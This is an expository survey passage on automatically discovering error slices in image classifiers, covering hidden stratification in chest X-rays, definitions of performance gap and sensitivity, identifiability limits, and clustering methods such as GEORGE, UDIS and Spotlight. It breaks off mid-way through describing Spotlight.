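# Automatic discovery of the input attributes on which a trained model fails

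## Attributes, groups of inputs, and what counts as a failure

Engineers usually judge a machine-learning classifier by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. Accuracy can be high even when the model repeatedly fails on one kind of input, such as photos taken at night. Researchers have built methods that look for such kinds of input automatically, without anyone listing candidates beforehand or labelling the data for them. The field is called slice discovery or blindspot discovery, among other names, and most of its work concerns images.

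The best-known example comes from radiology. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a neural network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test cases for drains, and the team measured the network's performance on each group separately using AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network reached 0.87 overall, 0.94 on collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 on those without. The overall figure stayed high because four fifths of the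 collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. But a drain means that a doctor has already found and treated the problem, so the network did worst on the untreated cases, which are the dangerous ones.

Newer models show the same pattern. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models trained on X-rays paired with text, and all six did worse on images without drains. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, kept eight large pretrained image models unchanged and trained a one-layer classifier on the output of each. For the smallest quarter of collapsed lungs, one classifier found 97% when the image showed a chest tube, but all eight did no better than guessing when it didn't.

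A model can avoid this failure. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, a study with ties to the vendor, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) evaluated a commercial model whose training labels covered 124 findings, and found no drop in performance on collapsed lungs without drains. The largest drop, still within their tolerance, was on patients who were not upright, and posture was the only property they tested that the 124 labels left out. They call this circumstantial evidence that thorough labelling helps, but it helps only with properties that somebody thought to label.

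### Terms

In the X-ray case, the network is the *target model*, the trained model whose weaknesses someone is looking for. The presence of a drain is an *attribute*, a property that inputs can share and that takes different values. Background, lighting and age are also attributes. X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain form a *slice*, a subset of inputs that share one or more attribute values. This slice is an *error slice* because the network does markedly worse on it than elsewhere. The radiologist's annotations are *attribute labels*. Automatic discovery is the attempt to find error slices without these labels.

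Embeddings and generators make the attempt possible. An *embedding* is a list of numbers representing an input, arranged so that similar inputs lie close together. A program can use embeddings to sort existing images into groups. A *generator* is a model that produces images, either from a text description or from a point in its *latent space*, the space of internal codes that it turns into pictures. A program can use a generator to create new images on which to test the trained model.

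The search for error slices normally uses *held-out data*, inputs that the target model never saw in training. The model may have memorised its training images, in which case its weak spots do not show up as errors on them.

### Performance gap and sensitivity

Suppose an engineer tests a cow-recognition model on 1,000 held-out cow photos. In 900 of them the cow stands on grass, and the model gets 95% right. In the other 100 the cow stands on sand, and the model gets 60% right. That makes 855 plus 60, or 915, correct answers, an overall accuracy of 91.5%.

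Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, define the *performance gap* of a model *f* on a slice Φ of a class *D* as

Gap(*f*, Φ) = accuracy of *f* on *D* − accuracy of *f* on Φ

and say that *f* underperforms on Φ when the gap exceeds a chosen threshold τ. The gap on sand is 91.5 − 60 = 31.5 points. With τ at 20 points, sand is an error slice.

Other authors, including Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) in *Domino*, compare the slice with everything outside it. The *Domino* experiments require a difference of at least 10 points. For the cows, the difference is 95 − 60 = 35 points. If a slice makes up a share *p* of its class, the gap between the slice and the whole class equals (1 − *p*) times the difference from the rest, so the choice of comparison hardly matters for a small slice. But if sand made up 80% of the photos, the same 35-point difference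 would leave a gap of only 7 points, and sand would fall below the threshold.

A slice also has to include the photos that the model classifies correctly. The model misclassifies 40 cows on sand, and those 40 photos have high *coherence*, meaning that they share a property a person can name. Accuracy on them is zero only because they were selected for being mistakes. The evidence that the model does badly on sand is its 60% accuracy on all 100 sand photos. Coherent errors are a reason to measure accuracy on all the photos that share the property, but that accuracy may turn out to be unremarkable.

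*Sensitivity* is how much the model's output changes when one attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, state the condition for an attribute *b* to count as a bias:

P(t̂ | I(*b* = *b*₁)) ≠ P(t̂ | I(*b* = *b*₂))

Here I(*b* = *b*₁) and I(*b* = *b*₂) are two versions of one image that differ only in *b*, and P(t̂ | I) is the model's prediction for image I. For the cows, the second version would show the same animal in the same pose, light and distance, but on sand instead of grass. Photo collections almost never contain such a pair, so Li and Xu use a generator and look for the attribute as a direction in its latent space.

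Both notions concern differences that a person can see and describe. Adversarial perturbations, which are studied separately, are changes to pixel values too small to notice that an attacker computes to change the model's output. Replacing the grass behind a cow with sand alters a large part of the picture, but people would still recognize the cow immediately. A model can give the right output under every perturbation below some limit on pixel change and still fail when the background is sand, because replacing the background far exceeds that limit.

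### When the gap points at the wrong attribute

Suppose the engineer then notes how far away the cow is in each photo. The cow is distant in 90 of the grass photos and 80 of the sand photos.

| Correct answers | Near | Distant | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 810 of 810 | 45 of 90 | 855 of 900 |
| Sand | 20 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 60 of 100 |
| All | 830 of 830 | 85 of 170 | 915 of 1,000 |

The model gets every near cow right and half of the distant ones, whatever they stand on, so distance explains the whole gap on the sand photos. If 17% of the sand photos showed distant cows, as in the class as a whole, accuracy on them would be 91.5% and the gap would be zero. The slice of distant cows has a gap of 41.5 points.

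An engineer who trusted the first calculation would collect more close-up photos of cows on beaches and gain nothing. Still, the 31.5 points are no mistake. Someone who uses this model on a beach where the cows keep their distance will find that it misses 40% of them. The gap is a sound forecast for inputs like those in the test set, and a poor guide to what needs fixing. (The table is not quite proof of zero sensitivity to sand, either. Sand could push some predictions up and others down, with the errors cancelling out.)

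Something similar has happened with X-rays. Earlier studies had found that models detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women, but the cause was unknown. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, noticed that drains were not equally common in the two sexes. In one of their two datasets, 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung had a drain, against 14.7% of such women. The difference in performance between the sexes was significant on test sets with the natural mix of drains (p < 0.001), but not once they equalised the share of drains (p > 0.1). Some difference may remain even though it was not significant, and the groups also differed in their other illnesses, so the paper is right to attribute a large part of the gap, rather than all of it, to reliance on drains.

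Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, measured both quantities for the same models. Earlier work had shown that commercial systems which classify faces by gender make the most errors on dark-skinned women, and they reproduced this with two classifiers of their own on a similar set of real portraits. But hair length was correlated with skin colour in those portraits, and almost no light-skinned women had short hair. They therefore generated 1,000 sets of eight matched faces in which only skin tone, hair length and gender varied. Changing the skin tone had no consistent effect on errors among faces of the same gender and hair length, while shorter hair raised the error rate for women. Their full analysis found effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair. The result covers only two research models and the attributes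 they controlled, and they suspect they missed one, earrings. It also doesn't change the original finding that errors were most common for dark-skinned women in the real portraits.

### Two cases that strain the definitions

Suppose some of the cow photos are so blurred that a person sees only a brown smear. The model fails on nearly all of them, so the gap is large. Blurring a sharp photo changes the output, so sensitivity is large as well. By both definitions, blur is a weakness of the model, but no model could do better because the blur has removed the evidence. It would be more worrying if a model still assigned 99% probability to "cow" for these photos.

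This happens in radiology, where a collapsed lung may not be visible at all on a film of a patient lying down, as Seah and colleagues point out. The radiologists who labelled their test set could consult CT reports and later films, so a label can be correct even if the image contains no evidence for it. The definitions lack a reference for what an observer could learn from the input. Balakrishnan and colleagues supplied one by asking five people about every attribute of each generated face. If a face was meant to look like a woman but people saw a man, they counted it as a man, and they discarded faces that people found ambiguous.

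Blurred photos may still belong on a list of failures, depending on who will read it. A user who knows that blur causes errors can retake the picture, but a developer can do little beyond making sure that the model is less confident when the image contains less evidence.

The other awkward case is a change that lowers confidence without causing an error. Suppose the model gives a cow a probability of 0.95 on grass and 0.65 on sand. Both answers are correct if the cut-off is 0.5, so this photo adds nothing to an accuracy gap, but its sensitivity is 0.30. Li and Xu's method searches for changes in predicted probability, so it would report sand. Olesen and colleagues rank their groups by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. The photo's contribution to that score would also rise, from 0.0025 to 0.1225.

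By the accuracy standard this is not a failure, but it leaves less room for further drops in the score. If poor light lowers both scores by another 0.20, the cow on sand falls to 0.45 and the model gets it wrong, while it still gets the cow on grass right. Olesen and colleagues found a similar shift in both of their datasets, where scores for collapsed lung were higher when a drain was present, in both men and women and in both sick and healthy lungs.

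A model can therefore depend on an attribute even when the gap is small. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much narrower difference than in 2019. Yet among patients without a collapsed lung, the model's confidence (how far its prediction lay from 0.5) differed between those with and without a drain. The drain labels for those patients came from another model, and of five images the researchers inspected, three were labelled "no drain" but showed one. Such mislabelling can make a gap look smaller than it is.

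### Where error slices come from

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published cases and sorted them by three common causes.

A model may never learn a rare slice, because training minimises the average error over all examples and a few unusual ones barely affect it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report such a case in a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of those in the cervical part of the bone, which accounted for 81 of the 643 fractures.

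A spurious correlation causes the failures in the drain example. When the thing to predict often appears with something easier to detect, the model may learn to detect the easier thing instead. Its errors are then concentrated in images that show one without the other, either a collapsed lung without a drain or a healthy lung with one. Eyuboglu and colleagues note that skin-cancer detectors have failed in the same way, by relying on the ink marks that dermatologists draw around suspicious spots.

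Wrong labels are the remaining cause. In a public set of bone and joint X-rays that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labelled "abnormal". A model trained on those labels scored an AUC of 0.76 on that disease, compared with 0.91 overall. In such cases it helps to check whether the test labels have the same fault, because if they do, some of the answers counted as errors are correct.

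Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give a fourth cause, visual features that are hard to see. Their hip-fracture detector did even worse on subtle fractures (90.0%) than on cervical ones. This cause probably also applies to the distant cows, since they are not rare (170 in 1,000) and nothing suggests that their labels are wrong. Causes can also overlap, as with degenerative joint disease, which is both hard to see and badly labelled.

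The cause affects how easily an automatic method can find the slice. In *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) planted each of the three causes in chest X-ray classifiers, then grouped the test images to recover it. They counted how many of the ten images most typical of the best group had the planted attribute, and compared that with its share among all the classifier's mistakes. Using images alone, grouping raised the share from 30% to 62% for the rare slice and from 47% to 57% for the correlation, but for wrong labels it stayed at 67%. Adding or substituting written reports and scan records did not reliably help, and only three of the seven combinations beat the plain list of mistakes. They attribute this to the small number of affected images in the test set, and all the combinations improved when they increased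 that number.

### From named attributes to automatic discovery

Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014), in *Towards Transparent Systems*, made an early attempt to describe failures systematically, using attributes named by people. They studied one model that recognised 60 celebrities and another that recognised 37 animal species. They described every image by a fixed list of yes-or-no attributes, 73 for faces and 85 for animals, such as "blonde hair" or "has paws". A program then clustered the misclassified images and looked for a few attributes that set each cluster apart from the images the model got right. This produced a "specification sheet", a short list of conditions under which to distrust the model, such as a face that is not frontal. The sheet could include only conditions based on attributes already on the fixed list.

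Oakden-Rayner and colleagues named this problem *hidden stratification*. It occurs when a class contains unrecognised subsets and a good average conceals poor results on some of them. They compared three ways of detecting it. First, experts can list more subsets in advance and label the test data accordingly, but they can only list the subsets they think of. Second, a person can read through the model's errors, which is how the drains were found, but may overlook a rare pattern. Third, a program can search for the subsets.

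Hospital records can lack the attributes on which a model fails. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the categories developers have on file. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that performance can degrade because of properties of the image signal itself, which clinical logs do not record.

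Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first tried a simple program that used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the target model's embeddings of a class's test images into two to five clusters. They then compared the cluster with the highest error rate to the one with the lowest. In the collapsed-lung class, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error one. The program used no drain labels, but a clinician comparing the two clusters would have had a good chance of seeing the difference. The same procedure mostly failed on the bone and joint X-rays, where images with metal hardware, which the model usually classified correctly, made up 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

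Later methods replaced nearly every part of this procedure. Domino groups errors using embeddings from a model trained on images and text together, and can describe each group in words. Li and Xu search a generator's latent space instead of using existing photos. Other methods map failure regions, which are connected parts of a space of inputs or scene settings where the target model fails.

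## What stands in for missing attribute labels

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' clustering program had no drain labels. It could pick out X-rays with drains only because they happened to lie close together in the network's embeddings. Every method that works without attribute labels depends on some similar substitute for them.

1. Without attribute labels, a method has only the inputs, the target model's outputs and perhaps the correct answers.
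2. Many different sets of attributes fit that evidence equally well.
3. So the evidence alone does not settle which groups of inputs are meaningful, and a method that singles some out must draw on something else.

The first premise only describes the task, but the second needs defending. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) defines the task in nearly the same terms as the first premise: a program receives a classifier and a set of images with their correct classes, and returns a ranked list of suspect groups.

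### The group of all mistakes

A search for the largest performance gap has to require that groups be meaningful, because otherwise it can simply return the model's mistakes. The cow-recognition model got 915 of 1,000 photos right. Its accuracy on the other 85 is zero, which is 91.5 points below its overall accuracy, and no group can have a larger gap. The engineer learns nothing from this group except that the model got those photos wrong. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) mention this group in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, a study of how to check classifiers for unfairness to subgroups, and call it a kind of overfitting. Any selection from the 85 mistakes also has zero accuracy, so about 4 × 10²⁵ groups tie for the largest gap.

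Favoring large groups doesn't stop the set of all mistakes from scoring highest. Kearns and colleagues multiply a group's gap by its share of the data, which gives 10% × 31.5 = 3.2 points for cows on sand, 17% × 41.5 = 7.1 for distant cows, and 8.5% × 91.5 = 7.8 for the set of all mistakes. That set always has the highest score because removing a mistake from it or adding a correctly classified photo lowers the product.

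Kearns and colleagues consider only groups that a rule from a restricted class can pick out, such as "distant and on sand". If the class is not too flexible, a performance gap measured on enough data will also hold for new inputs. But somebody has to choose the features that the rules use, which brings back the problem of missing attributes.

### Two descriptions of the same photos

Suppose two numbers determine each cow photo, the sandiness of the ground *z*₁ and the distance of the cow *z*₂. Suppose also that across the collection they are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

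*u* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2  *v* = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

The variance of each new number is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Because they are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent, so *u* and *v* are independent standard normal variables too. A high *u* means a distant cow on sand, and a high *v* means a distant cow on grass. A generator that took *u* and *v* as its inputs, and converted them back to sandiness and distance before drawing, would produce the same photos equally often. Nobody could tell from the photos which pair of attributes the generator used, so the preference for sandiness and distance comes from people rather than from the photos.

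A representation is *disentangled* if each of its numbers tracks one attribute. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that images alone can't identify such a representation, whether or not the underlying variables are normally distributed. For any two or more independent variables that have a density, infinitely many one-to-one remappings leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. (If the variables aren't normal, one can transform each into a normal variable, rotate, and reverse the transformation.) A representation that disentangles the old variables therefore mixes the new ones, although the images are the same in both cases. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the result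 holds even with infinite data.

The theorem assumes independent attributes, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. It places no restrictions on the process that generates the images, but real images have more structure. A method can succeed in practice, without contradicting the theorem, if it is biased towards certain solutions and that bias happens to suit the data.

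It also concerns images alone, whereas an engineer looking for error slices knows which images the model got wrong. That is real information. If the error rate depends only on distance, then distance stands out from *u* and *v* as the one direction along which the error rate changes, and clustering methods that take errors into account can exploit this. But they then assume that failures follow one attribute at a time. If sand and distance contributed equally to the errors, the error rate would change along *u*, and the same reasoning would present "distant and on sand" as a single attribute. (As a description of where the model fails, that would be perfectly fair.)

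Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six disentanglement methods on seven collections of simple images. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well a model separated the attributes. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some runs were good, but the team found no reliable way to recognise them without labels. Settings that had scored best on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials when only the seed changed, but in 59.3% when they were applied to a different dataset chosen at random. The difficulty of recognising good runs may matter more than the theorem to someone looking for unknown weaknesses, since a method that sometimes works is of limited use if they can't tell when it has worked.

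### One table of data, two causes

A similar result applies to identifying the attributes a model *should* rely on. Engineers often pool data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or time periods. Some attributes have the same relation to the correct answer in every environment, while others are spurious and may mislead the model in a new one. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) used red and green handwritten digits to show that pooled data can be insufficient to determine which attributes are spurious.

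| What matches the label | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

Pooling two environments in equal parts can produce exactly this table in two ways. Shape may be the stable attribute, matching the label 75% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Or colour may be the stable attribute, matching the label 85% of the time in every environment, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. A classifier that relies on colour will break down in new environments in the first case, but colour is the right attribute to use in the second.

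Lin and colleagues built two datasets, one in which shape was the stable attribute and one in which colour was. They tested models on new images in which the spurious attribute matched the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, a method that infers the environments from a first model's behaviour, scored 67.2% on the shape dataset and 17.8% on the colour dataset. A method that received the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7%. So EIIL did well on the shape dataset because its built-in preference happened to suit that dataset.

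Their theorem extends the example by showing that, for any pooled distribution that arises from a causal process of the kind they study, another process produces the same distribution with different stable attributes. The theorem assumes that the learner gets only inputs and labels. Side information, such as the time or place of each photo, can identify the stable attributes under two conditions. It must add no information about the label once the stable attributes are known, and it must allow some split of the data in which each spurious attribute's relation to the label changes. In one test, the task was to recognise smiles in face photos where smiling was correlated with gender. Ordinary training reached 47.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. Their method reached 67.3% with seven annotations such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not gender. A method given gender labels reached 75.0%.

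An engineer can still find an error slice by measuring low accuracy on digits whose colour and shape disagree, just as the gap for cows on sand was real whatever its cause. The theorem limits the diagnosis, because the pooled data don't show whether the model should have ignored colour. Even environment labels may not settle that. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlimited data can be useless if the spurious attributes behave alike in every environment. It also gives cases where the data suffice but no fast algorithm can extract the answer, if a related search problem is as hard as the paper assumes.

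### The search is hard even with a list of attributes

Kearns and colleagues study an easier case, in which the attributes are known and the only task is to find the worst group. They imagine a classifier that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black applicants and half of the white applicants, so the disparity shows only when someone checks combinations of race and gender. Thirty yes-or-no attributes already produce about a billion groups, counting only those whose members share some subset of the 30. The amount of data needed to estimate all their rates grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so the obstacle is computing time.

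They proved that this search is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*. In that problem, some rule in a given class predicts the labels clearly better than guessing, though perhaps far from perfectly, and the learner must find a rule that beats guessing by a little. If false alarms are unusually common in a group, membership in it helps predict them. Conversely, a rule that predicts false alarms picks out such a group. For the cows, an engineer would mark each photo "right" or "wrong" and train a second model to predict the mark.

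Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can solve this learning problem in every case, even for rules as simple as "A and B and C". *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) extended this result to normally distributed data and groups that lie on one side of a flat cut through the space. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) did the same for cuts that must pass through the centre, which define about the simplest kind of group. Both results rest on the presumed difficulty of Learning With Errors, a problem used in cryptography. They are relevant to slice discovery because a flat cut through an embedding is a natural way to define a slice, and embeddings often have hundreds of dimensions.

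But these are worst cases. Kearns and colleagues point out that the equivalence also helps the engineer, since any learning algorithm that does well on a particular dataset can serve as a search tool for that dataset. They used ordinary regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and it worked well enough to train classifiers with roughly equal false-alarm rates. An engineer still can't treat an empty result as proof that the model has no problems, because the search may have missed something.

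### Five substitutes

In practice, researchers replace the missing labels with one of five things, or a mixture of them.

| Substitute | Two inputs count as similar if | Attributes it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The target model's own embedding | the target processes them alike | those the target never learned to detect |
| An outside embedding | another model places them close together | those that the other model blurs |
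| A generator | a small adjustment turns one into the other | those it cannot draw or cannot change separately |
| A language model's vocabulary | the same phrase describes both | those that people seldom put into words |
| A simulator's parameters | they share a setting | those its programmers left out |

Three of the six methods that Plumb and colleagues compare use the target's own embedding, which contains the differences that affect the target's predictions. But because a classifier is trained to tell classes apart, differences within a class can fade. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes the extreme form, *neural collapse*, in which the embeddings of each class's training images shrink towards a single point late in training. If all cow images ended up at one point, no clustering could separate cows on sand from cows on grass. This is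 probably less of a problem on held-out images, where *Hypernym Bias* (2025) found no such collapse in a large image classifier. A more persistent problem is that the embedding lacks features the target never learned to detect. A hip-fracture detector that never learned to detect subtle fractures will place them among the healthy hips, so its embedding can't be used to group them.

Theory also supports using the target's embedding. According to *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024), ordinary classifier training on class labels recovers the variables behind the data up to a linear transformation, if the data arise in a particular way. But a linear transformation can rotate the axes by 45 degrees, so the embedding's axes could still mix sandiness and distance.

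An embedding from a separate model may preserve information that the target model has lost. Domino uses CLIP, which is trained to place images close to their captions. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) lists requirements for a perfect embedding of this type, such as distinguishing a brown cow beside a white horse from a white cow beside a brown horse, and a cow to the left of a fence from one to the right. It concludes that CLIP does not meet them all. Domino might therefore miss a failure that occurs only on cows to the left of fences.

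*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that people who caption images systematically leave out certain kinds of information, and that models trained on those captions reason poorly about what is left out. This affects CLIP and any method that asks a language model to suggest attributes. Someone who captions a photo of a cow on a beach will probably mention the beach but not that the cow fills 2% of the frame, even though distance caused the cow model's errors. A fixed list of named concepts has the same weakness. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which uses such a list to find slices, needs concept annotations that are complete, accurate and able to describe the failures.

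With a generator, an engineer can change an attribute and watch the target's output, but the list of possible changes is never complete. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies this problem in a simple linear model where a classifier adds up evidence from the object itself and from several misleading attributes. If the object contributes 1.0 and two misleading attributes contribute 0.6 each, the classifier errs when both attributes favor the wrong class, because the total is 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2. In a typical image, both favor the right class, and reversing only one gives 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so the answer stays correct. An engineer who changes one attribute at a time and looks only for wrong answers will therefore miss both. Measuring the change in the score, as the definition of sensitivity requires, would catch them.

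The edits can also go wrong, for instance by changing the cow along with the background, and the automatic checks meant to catch these errors make mistakes. Alavi measured how imperfect edits affect retraining the classifier. When given a library of the exact changes built into two standard benchmarks, the method beat competitors that had group labels. With edits from a generator, it did less well than with exact edits but still improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks.

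A simulator avoids that trouble because each setting can change on its own. Plumb and colleagues built a very small one that draws squares, circles and other objects with known colours, sizes and textures, so that they could know every blindspot of the models they trained on its images. However, the settings are themselves attribute labels. If a driving simulator has no setting for wet leaves on the camera, searching its settings won't reveal that wet leaves cause failures.

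### Whether practical assumptions are good enough

A practitioner might reply that this matters little, because embeddings and generators have useful assumptions built in and often produce groups that make sense to people. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) offers one such assumption, that a coherent group lies compactly along the surface that the data form in an embedding. On data with two known attributes, replacing a broad group with a more specific one always increased compactness, so compactness can stand in for human judgement on that data.

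Recent theory has strengthened the reply. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, proved that attributes are recoverable without labels, up to their order and the scale of each, under two main conditions. (There are also technical ones.) If *f* is the process that turns attributes into an image, the first condition is

∂*f*/∂*z*ᵢ · ∂*f*/∂*z*ⱼ = 0 for every two attributes *i* ≠ *j*

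One condition is that changing one attribute moves the pixel values in a direction perpendicular to the change from any other. Li and Xu use a related idea when they penalise overlap between directions in a generator's latent space. The other condition is that every combination of attribute values can occur. If the attributes are independent, it is enough that at most one of them is normally distributed, which rules out the example of the two normal variables.

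Simon and colleagues illustrate the second condition with a ball on a rectangular field. One can describe its position by length and width, or by distance and angle from the centre, and the perpendicularity condition allows both. The second condition favours length and width, because every length can occur with every width, whereas the greatest possible distance depends on the angle. On a round field, it would favour distance and angle. The choice therefore depends on the shape of the data and may not match what people find meaningful.

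Tests on artificial data supported the theory. Models trained to satisfy the first condition often came close to perfect recovery, while models without it failed despite fitting the data equally well. The evidence from images is thinner. Removing the tendency towards perpendicular effects from a standard model lowered its disentanglement score (1 is perfect) from 0.53 to 0.18 on pictures of simple 3D scenes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on flat shapes. So the condition matters, but the score on flat shapes was poor even before the change. Enforcing the condition on large images remains an open problem. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reached related results with other conditions on how attributes affect the data, and its guarantee covers groups of variables.

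Error slices probably don't meet these conditions. Sand is brighter than grass, so replacing grass with sand and turning up the light both brighten the background. The two changes therefore aren't perpendicular, though anyone would call ground and lighting separate attributes. The requirement that every combination of attributes occur is a bigger problem, because spurious correlations cause errors on rare combinations. Balakrishnan and colleagues found almost no light-skinned women with short hair in their real portraits. The theory allows rare combinations but not missing ones, and the two are hard to tell apart in a small sample.

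The reply is therefore right about many individual successes, but it gives no way to recognise the failures. *Beyond Metadata* notes that in medical imaging, groups found without metadata may still mean nothing to a clinician. A larger model of the same kind does not help when the evidence itself is ambiguous. *Identifiability of Relational Queries in Multi-View Pretraining* (2026) proves this for questions about relations in data with several views, and its short proof also applies here. If two possible worlds produce the same evidence but require different answers, any fixed procedure gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. Only a new kind of evidence helps. For the cow model, someone could collect it in an afternoon by noting the distance in a hundred photos, but they would first have to think of distance as the attribute to record.

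## Grouping a model's mistakes in existing data

An engineer who hasn't considered that distance from the camera might cause errors could think of it after seeing twenty misclassified photos of tiny cows side by side. Most slice-discovery methods try to produce such groups from existing data, and they follow a similar procedure.

1. Turn every held-out input into an embedding, using the target model or another one.
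2. Search the embeddings for groups of neighbours that contain many mistakes.
3. Rank the groups, so that a person needs to look at only a few.
4. Have a person or a text model name what the members of each group share.

On the 1,000 cow photos, a program that did this perfectly would put the 170 photos of distant cows at the top of its list. The engineer would look through them, notice that the cows are far away, and measure accuracy on every photo of a distant cow, including any the program had left out.

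The second step must find groups of examples that are similar and that the model often misclassifies, and these two goals compete. Grouping by similarity alone can return brown cows that the model classifies correctly, and grouping by error alone returns the 85 mistakes, whether or not they are similar. The methods differ mainly in when and how strongly errors influence the groups.

### Clustering first and counting errors afterwards

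*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) introduced GEORGE, which groups images by the target model's own embeddings, without using the model's errors. It compresses the embeddings with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together, then clusters each class separately. It chooses the number of clusters using the *silhouette score*. If an image lies at an average distance *a* from the rest of its cluster and *b* from the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*). An image with *a* = 2 and *b* = 5 scores 0.6, and one halfway between two clusters scores about 0. GEORGE then retrains the model with more weight on the clusters where it does badly.

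Clustering within classes helps when the target model relies on a spurious correlation. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) discusses a bird classifier that recognises land and water backgrounds instead of land birds and waterbirds. Its embedding would mostly describe backgrounds, so a cluster might contain all the birds photographed on land, most of them land birds that the model classifies correctly. Within the waterbird class, a cluster of birds photographed on land would contain mostly mistakes. Because GEORGE clusters each class separately, it can't find a weakness that spans classes. It also needs enough images in each class, and its clustering failed on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50 validation images per class.

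*UDIS* (Krishnakumar, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) also clusters first, but from the bottom up. Every image starts as its own cluster, and the method repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the total spread within clusters. It cuts the resulting tree where the average silhouette score is highest, while keeping each cluster between 5 and 100 images. It then drops every cluster on which the model's accuracy exceeds two thirds of its overall accuracy, and shows the rest from least to most accurate. It shows each image with a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the prediction, and includes the nearest high-accuracy cluster for comparison with each cluster shown.

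One test of UDIS used a smile detector trained on photos in which smiles were deliberately made more common among black-haired people and less common among everyone else. The heatmaps for the worst clusters highlighted the hair. Another cluster showed people in hats, which is consistent with the skew because that dataset seldom labels them as black-haired. In a test on everyday scenes, UDIS found a cluster of images that contained screens but that a classifier had labelled "cup", probably because cups often stand beside screens in its training photos.

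Five images is very few, though. Their detector for ordinary face photos was 92% accurate, so a cluster passes the filter if its accuracy is below 61.3%. A five-image cluster with two mistakes is 60% accurate and passes. If mistakes fell at random, about 5% of five-image clusters would have at least two. With hundreds of clusters to filter, some small ones will look like failures by chance, and the engineer needs new images to identify them.

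### Searching directly for high loss

Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, doesn't divide up the whole embedding. It moves a ball through it to find where the target model's average loss is highest. (Loss is the quantity that training minimises, and it is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability.) An image with embedding *x*ᵢ and loss ℓᵢ receives the weight

*k*ᵢ = max(1 − τ‖*x*ᵢ − μ‖², 0)

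where μ is the centre of the ball and τ sets how narrow it is. With τ = 1, an image at the centre has weight 1, an image at distance 0.5 has weight 0.75, and an image at distance 1 or more has weight 0. The program adjusts μ and τ to

maximise Σ *k*ᵢℓᵢ / Σ *k*ᵢ subject to Σ *k*ᵢ ≥ *S*

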